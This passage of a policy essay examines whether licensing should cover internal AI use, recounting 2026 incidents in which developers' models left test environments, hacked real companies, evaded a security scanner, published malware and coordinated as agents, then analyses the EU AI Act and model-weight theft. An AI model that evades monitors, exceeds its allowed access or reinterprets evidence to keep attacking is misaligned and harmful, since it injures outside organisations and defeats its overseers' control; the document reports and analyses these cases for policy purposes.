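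Acharya and Delaney (2025) put more weight on security in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They noted that companies use their strongest systems for months before release, which makes those systems an attractive target for foreign governments. They doubted that the companies could keep them out. They also described how a model might copy itself outside its developer's control or sabotage the training of the next model.

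These arguments support oversight of internal use, but they aren't enough on their own to justify requiring a developer to get permission for it. Internal use can also look like ordinary research. Anthropic told Axios that training and evaluating exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release is part of its "standard R&D process". A company may try dozens of versions and drop most of them within days. If every trial counted as deployment, a law like New York's original RAISE Act would need very broad research exemptions, and a license would be unworkable. Staff are also a small, identifiable group whose access the company can cut off in minutes.

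The best evidence for this side is OpenAI's experience with its long-running model. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in several weeks. A developer that could not try a model on its own staff would find such faults later, when customers were already using it.

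The same episode can be used against the research view. The failures appeared after the model had passed the existing tests, at least one of them had effects outside the company, and OpenAI itself called the activity "internal deployment" and its resumption "redeployment". A company's choice of words does not bind a court, but this one seems accurate, because the staff were using the model to get work done and the company learned about its faults from that use.

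Separating trials from sustained use narrows the disagreement. A snapshot that ten researchers try for a week is an experiment. Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding and data generation, is much closer to a product, though only its maker uses it. The state laws already suggest such a boundary when they mention a decision to use a model "extensively internally", but they don't define how much use is extensive. A workable rule could depend on the number of people or amount of computing power involved, or on whether the model can change the company's own code and security systems. It would need to cover tests separately, because even a brief test involving few people can do damage, as a series of incidents in 2026 showed.

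### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their test environment and, over several days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model. Many copies of that model were running at once as autonomous agents, and they had found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work.

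The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) identifies as OpenAI's strongest publicly available model at the time, and these agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that Hugging Face warned of exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The agents also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

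Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the company's role on July 21.

Safeguards on released models made it harder for Hugging Face to analyze the attack, which had been carried out by models running with reduced safeguards. When its staff tried to use leading commercial models for the analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines.

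OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its investigation found that it had not extended the protections it gives customers to all of its internal tests. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. In its current form, the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the same setup as ChatGPT. The company admitted that a team had seen early signs in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related problem in July had not understood the significance of those signs.

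Most of these findings come from the company that caused the damage, but METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organization, investigated the models' behavior independently and published their own report. OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and made monitoring mandatory for tests of its stronger models.

OpenAI made one correction that matters especially for licensing. Its first announcement called the model mainly responsible a "pre-release model", which suggested that the company planned to release it to the public. A week later, OpenAI said that the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release" and that staff had since deactivated and encrypted it.

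### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases among about 141,000 test runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth, involving the early version of Opus 4.6, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In all four, an outside contractor had built the test, and Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet available.

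Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organization's systems and stopped once it recognized that they were real. The early Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. When Anthropic contacted two of the first three organizations, neither had noticed anything.

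In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgment, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

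The second account is more convincing because it rests on experiments, but it gives less reason to rely on tests before release. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. However, the models never tried to hide what they were doing or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack something. Anthropic also found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth.

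Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's first three cases, attributed the incident to the same fault in its test environment and denied that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had escaped (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta promised a full account after its investigation. It was the third major AI lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had misbehaved, and all the incidents known by then had happened in internal evaluations, not in customers' hands (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

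The public learned from the Wall Street Journal on September 18 that Google's Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies, again because the fictional targets in an exercise shared names with real businesses. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, who said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Before that report, Google had been one of the few large developers without a disclosed lapse, as Sabin (2026) observed in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, although Irregular says it had told all the relevant laboratories about the flaws in late July.

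Tests can go wrong even when the testers know that the model is online. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access in its own hacking tests and recorded 19 unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was running without its hacking safeguards at the time. Better isolation would not have prevented these actions, because the testers had chosen to allow internet access.

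### What a license at release would have reached

A deployment license would not have applied to the use that led to any of these intrusions. The companies that lost data were harmed by models that nobody had deployed, or by a released model in a use that was not deployment. Nobody would ever have applied for a license for OpenAI's research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and would presumably have had a license under a licensing system, but the conditions would have applied to the version customers use, which has safeguards. Anthropic's four cases occurred in the kind of evaluation the company runs before release, which the state laws exempt.

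The harm was far below the level that New York's original act called critical. The known losses are exposed data, deleted records and the cost of cleaning up. Lawsuits and the criminal law on computer intrusion can deal with damage of that size, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted licenses only where other rules were inadequate. But victims can sue only if they know about the injury. Two of the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered learned of it only because Anthropic checked its records and told them.

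Rules on how developers run and report tests would address the problem more directly. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. The European Commission has also asked developers how they contain their models. Such rules would apply to prototypes that will never be sold as well as to products about to launch.

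Conditions on pre-release testing would be needed even more if governments introduced deployment licenses. To decide whether a model is safe to release, an agency would have to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and developers would have to run more hacking tests to find out. A license that set no conditions for those tests would increase the activity that led to the break-ins.

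## How the EU's AI Act treats models that have not been released

Most American definitions of deployment exclude a company's use of its own model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less clear. It applies after either of two events, one of which can happen entirely inside a company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act therefore covers a frontier model that no outsider has used, and the European Commission may soon have to take a position in cases against Anthropic and OpenAI.

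### Placing on the market and putting into service

*Article 3* of the Act defines "placing on the market" as making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. The supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity", but it can be free. Both a paid API and a company's free download fit this definition.

"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a program to screen job applications and uses it on its own applicants has put it into service, even if it never sells a copy. New York's original RAISE Act similarly counted use as deployment. Confusingly, the EU calls any organization that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer", so a developer's customers are usually deployers too.

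The Act also separates systems from models. A model is the trained component, while a system also includes the software, interface and computers that let the model receive requests and act on them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. In AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place a system on the market or put it into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only when companies place them on the market. On a plain reading, the Act therefore covers a system that a developer puts into service for its own use, but not the model inside it.

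This matters because the duties most relevant to frontier developers apply to models rather than systems. The Act's detailed requirements for systems mainly cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and an internal coding assistant would seldom qualify as high-risk. The duties to assess large-scale risks and protect the weights fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the threshold for these duties as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

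### How the Act might cover internal use

In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early paper on internal deployment, interpreted the Act's phrase "putting into service" as referring to it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), by one of the same authors, examines the question in more detail. It accepts that the answer is still open, but argues that the Act's provisions fit together best if they cover most internal use.

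The most direct argument relies on the literal wording of the definition of "putting into service". "Supply" appears to mean making something available, and the definition expressly includes a company's own use. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are staff or customers. By this argument, a developer that gives an unreleased system to its staff in Europe has put that system into service.

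Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo doubts that this interpretation will prevail, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between the two events.

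The Act could also cover an unreleased system because of where its users are. It applies to deployers located in the EU, which could include a developer whose staff in the EU use its system. It also applies to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. For example, if an unreleased system in California writes research code that engineers in the company's Paris office use, the Act could apply to that system even though it never left California.

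These arguments mostly concern systems. For models, Pistillo makes a three-step argument that relies on Recital 97. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals cannot override the articles.

1. Bare weights are of little use to staff, so the developer builds a system around them, with an interface, tools and permissions.
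2. When the developer makes that system available to its staff, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service. The duties for models then apply.

Pistillo adds that it would be strange if the Act instead covered internal systems built on small, specialized models but omitted those built on the most capable ones. Pistillo concedes that the legislators may have intended this, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models are lighter overall than its duties for systems.

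Another sentence in the same recital weakens the argument. It says the obligations for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential for providing a product or a service ..." and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but leaves it out of the summary of the argument.

The sentence is hard to set aside, because the argument for covering internal models depends on the recital that contains it. If both parts of Recital 97 apply, the third step works for some internal uses and fails for others, depending on how they affect outsiders. Pistillo also cites Commission guidelines that give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. That example fits the recital only if it means processes that customers depend on or that affect people's rights.

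### The exceptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exception narrow. A general-purpose model that staff use for both experiments and legal work has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act applies to a system used for the latter once the company has put it into service.

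Since the Act defines neither kind of research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from REACH, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a model to behave deceptively, to see whether safety training removes the deception, is scientific research, while looking for ways to use the company's AI chips more efficiently is product research.

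Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law describes it broadly, including applied and privately funded work. The purpose of research is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. A developer could reasonably claim a wider exception than Pistillo allows.

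Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development carried out on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. In Pistillo's reading, this exclusion ends when staff start using the system for their work. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by concluding that the Act does not apply while a company is building and testing a system, but does apply once anyone inside or outside the company uses it, unless the company built and uses it only for science.

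IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, reads the Act more narrowly, as regulating only models that are on the EU market. It says research models are excluded both by Article 2(8) and by the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers for the public, also lists research before release among the Act's exemptions.

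Pistillo has the better argument about systems, because the definition of "putting into service" mentions a company's own use. For models, the narrower view is more convincing because it follows the ordinary meaning of "market", whereas the wider view relies on a recital to count staff access as placing a model on the market.

### Two cases

The first case is a model that a developer uses only to build its successor. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, has done this kind of work by making the training of those models more efficient. The exception for science would probably not help the developer, because the successor is meant to be a product. The developer would have a better argument under Recital 97 that this is a purely internal process, because its current products run without the model and the successor is not yet on sale.

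The Commission could reply that the successor will soon be on sale, and that the developer could not have made it without the older model. But the recital refers to "providing" a product, which more naturally describes serving customers than developing a product to sell them later, so the developer would probably win. This result is uncomfortable because Recital 110 of the same Act includes models training other models among the risks that general-purpose models may pose.

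The EU's voluntary code for developers partly makes up for this. Working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. Before placing a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on it. The report must describe how the company developed the model, whether it has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The AI Office could therefore learn about an unreleased model from the report on its successor, but only shortly before the successor goes on the market.

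Suppose a company's staff use an unreleased model to help run a paid service. The model screens customers' requests to the company's released chatbot and suspends the accounts of people who appear to be misusing it. Under California's law, the company has not deployed the screening model, because no third party can use it. Under Recital 97, the company would have much more difficulty arguing that the EU's Act does not cover the model, because screening is plausibly essential to the service and suspending accounts may affect people's rights. The research exceptions would not apply either, because the company is using the model in its daily business.

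The developer's best defense would be that it operates outside the EU. If the model, the servers and the staff are all in California, it is doubtful that the company has put anything into service "for own use in the Union". Because the screening decisions affect European customers, the Act could cover the system through its output, but the rules for models contain no equivalent provision. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled.

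### Duties that begin during training

One duty can arise before a model is finished. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This duty is a form of registration rather than a license requirement. *Recital 112*, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can know early because they plan training carefully and allocate the computing power in advance. For example, a company that has reserved enough machines for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows from the start that it will pass the 10²⁵ threshold.

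Read literally, Article 52 would not impose this duty until a model's release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. The Commission's guidelines avoid that result by treating a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the Commission treats it as the same model throughout its later development. The developer of a model intended for the market therefore has duties from the main training run onward. A developer that never plans to sell a model in Europe could still argue that it has nothing to notify.

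Article 53 requires technical documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model. A developer that kept no records during training will struggle to produce this at release, so in practice developers start documenting during training, even if the legal duty begins later.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or a change in who has access. They also agree to proceed with a model's "development", release or use only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The condition on development resembles that of a development license, except that each company decides for itself whether it has met it. The code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, with further ones if circumstances change. Companies may also decline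 to sign, as Meta did, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Theft, leaks and incident reports

The Act handles theft more directly than the American definitions of deployment do, because it makes security a separate duty. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft among the dangers to consider, and extends the protection to the model's entire life where appropriate.

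The code defines what "adequate" means. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include insiders and non-state outside groups. It then protects the model until it has published the weights or securely deleted them. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insiders include background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights, and isolated test environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

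A signatory can introduce these protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. It does not have to apply them to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, because a thief could download a better model for free. The code requires protection only against the attackers a signatory expects, given what its models can do, and does not expressly require protection against foreign governments.

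Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing a copy of the weights causes none of these until someone uses them, unless the developer's loss of exclusive control counts as serious harm to property. A developer could therefore argue that the Act's wording does not require it to report the theft, though signatories of the code accept a separate commitment on incidents. A test that injures outsiders fits the definition more easily, because Recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

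### The Commission's inquiries

The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 gave the Commission a reason to settle some of these questions. On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the Act's panel of scientific experts and raised the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The AI Office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both signed the code, about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models.

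KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had their replies by November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

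Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible but hard to find in Article 2, because most of the article's provisions depend on somebody supplying or using AI, and a break-in does not supply the victim with a model. The Act does mention effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes the dangers a provider must manage once the Act already applies to it.

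The Commission's case would be stronger against some models than others. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" release and already had a duty to manage risks from the model's use. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 weeks before releasing the finished one. The guidelines would treat both versions as one model, so Anthropic's duties would have begun during training.

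The argument for the research exception is strongest for the prototype that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The Commission could object that the exception does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, run to gather data and check that a system complies with the law, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

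Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then examine how a company with models on the European market manages its risks, and might not need to prove that the Act covered the prototype itself. The code gives this approach some support, because it requires signatories' safety frameworks to take account of the models they are "developing" and "using" as well as those they sell.

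## Leaks and thefts of model weights

The European Commission can fine a developer for poor security, but a fine cannot recover copied weights. Since 2022, outsiders have obtained the weights of several commercial models against their owners' wishes, and the owners never recovered all the copies. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's most capable weights. In the best-documented cases, an intruder broke into a small company's systems, and two larger companies had given the weights to people outside.

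### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022 an intruder got into the company's code repositories, and its software and image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Nobody outside Anlatan had a right to those weights, so this was a theft. Anlatan filed copyright complaints about the copies, and a Japanese page on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces some of them. One complaint to Google was about a notebook, a shared document that runs code on Google's computers, that was distributing the stolen files. Anlatan noted that Google's form would not accept the notebook's address.

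The page is about Anything V3.0, an image model that the page's author suspected of containing NovelAI's work. Suspicions like this are hard to settle because people can blend two image models by averaging their weights, which produces a new file that matches neither original.

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it and agreed not to use it commercially, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta approved applicants case by case, and everyone it approved held the weights lawfully. A week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so no central server holds it.

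Meta sent takedown requests to the websites where copies appeared. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice about one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which Meta alleged copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use". That copy went offline, but the torrents kept working. CyberScoop reported that someone asked for a torrent link to be added to Meta's own GitHub page for the model. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who later wrote S. 2938, sent Meta a letter demanding an explanation.

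It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, but better models already existed. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a strong and unfamiliar model called "Miqu". VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the CEO, Arthur Mensch, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The customer had the weights lawfully, but its employee had no permission to publish them. Mistral had trained the model on top of Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests,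 although Mensch called it an old model.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognize its model. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked, which helps to find the person responsible. A watermark does not stop people from sharing or using the copies. Mensch did not try to have Miqu removed, but he commented on its page that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

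Both leaks began when a developer gave outsiders the model weights, though access to a service might have been enough. Under today's American definitions, a deployment license would clearly have covered only Mistral's release. A developer that gives customers a frontier model for their own work has deployed it, as Mistral did with a predecessor of sorts to Miqu, so Mistral would have needed the license before the leak. Meta's release to researchers might fall under the exceptions for evaluation or research.

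### Claims and near misses

Leading developers now mostly keep their main models on servers they control, which makes a leak like LLaMA's less likely. It also means that a theft could remain secret. NovelAI's thief and LLaMA's leaker published what they had, but an intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of a Financial Times investigation in December 2026, notes that the newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This offers some reassurance, but companies do not always know what has happened on their own systems. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' computers.

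Some reported leaks are false or doubtful. In November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to be publishing a stolen snapshot of Anthropic's next large model, with about 14 trillion parameters in 772 files. The uploader named the first file and said the rest would follow. The evidence for the snapshot's origin is weak. The codename "numbat" had been public since a leak of Anthropic's software in March, so a forger could have known it, and anyone can fill files of the right shape with numbers that are consistent with each other. The uploader also said the snapshot came from about 93 percent of the way through training, but Anthropic said at the end of November that it had not yet begun the main training run of its next frontier model. The uploader may have meant a different model. Running the complete model and measuring its abilities would be a much better test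 of the claim.

Other thefts and leaks involved secrets about how to build AI. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while working secretly with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Such files could help a company train its own model, but they do not contain a model that anyone can run.

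In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that no training data or algorithms are believed to have been exposed. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. Anthropic asked for more than 8,000 copies to be removed and said that its model weights were safe, according to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*.

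Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. For licensing, though, losing weights is worse, because a rival that steals only a method still has to train a model.

Distillation and unauthorized use of a model are also often called leaks or thefts, though neither requires anyone to take the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a government warning about distillation. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission had a contractor's login.

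### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer's weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore defines five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop. It identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a building, and estimates how feasible each is for attackers with different resources. A summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the benchmarks for each level as preliminary.

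| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | A hundred professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
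| 5 | The same agencies' highest priorities | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A level 5 attacker has a thousand times the budget of a level 3 attacker. It also has advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal protection in its home country, access to communications networks, and techniques unknown to the public.

Much of what level 3 requires is good practice in other industries. The developer must keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reduce the number of people who can reach them, hire outsiders to attack its defenses, and have a program for spotting employees who might steal.

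At Level 5, researchers would train and study models on networks with no connection to the outside world. Special hardware would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much as a bank's security chips use a secret key without revealing it. Physical limits on bandwidth would slow copying. At ten megabits per second, the 7.72-terabyte snapshot that burner22 described would take about 71 days to copy. RAND thought that some of these measures might take five years to develop, and that developers would need help from the government's security agencies.

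Several researchers have since tried to plan how to reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes data center requirements that engineers can update and that slow research as little as possible. It describes the goal as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, which falls short of a guarantee. Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and also expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. If that is right, the budgets in the table are already out of date, because they predate AI agents that can break into a company by themselves. A group that could once defeat only level 1 might now defeat level 2 for the same money.

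### How secure the leading developers are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 should withstand ordinary criminals but not a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not confirm it. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the newspaper that the companies did not fully meet even level 3, which she considered far too low against China.

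ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which disputed the rating. Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models from states was a matter of national security and would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic's earlier statements are consistent with the reported level. When it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and an early version of a limit on outgoing data. It said these controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Outsiders can seldom check such descriptions because developers do not publish a rating. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, a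 speaker had to rely on a personal estimate of developers' security levels and said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is the strongest sign that it is dissatisfied with its own security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a November 30 essay in which Amodei said the company had put off its next main training run by at least six weeks to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and to improve the model's alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if the company is not satisfied by January.

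Six weeks is not much time if level 5 takes years to reach, and the company alone will decide whether it has done enough. But the timing is sensible, because the protections have to be ready when training starts.

More security costs money and may slow research, which helps explain why companies under commercial pressure have not adopted more of it. The measures Rosen named are restrictions on what employees may see, changes to supply chains and stricter working procedures. A developer falls behind its rivals if it adopts these measures and they do not. The public also bears much of the damage from a theft, so a developer that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on security.

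### Why nobody can recall a model

Published model weights are harder to recall than cars, because a carmaker knows how many cars it built and can contact most of the owners to replace a faulty part. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. They probably broke no law, because Microsoft had released it under Apache 2.0, an irrevocable license that lets anyone redistribute the model.

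Nobody could count the copies of a leaked model. A website may record how often people download a file, but not what they do with it afterwards, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. If a developer persuaded 99 out of 100 sites to delete the model, people could still download it from the last one.

Theft also lets people use a model without the developer's safeguards. The filters that block dangerous requests are usually separate programs on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights is free of them immediately. Other safeguards are trained into the model, but a thief can remove them, as people already do with open models. Developers usually do this safety training last, so a snapshot stolen partway through training may not have these safeguards at all.

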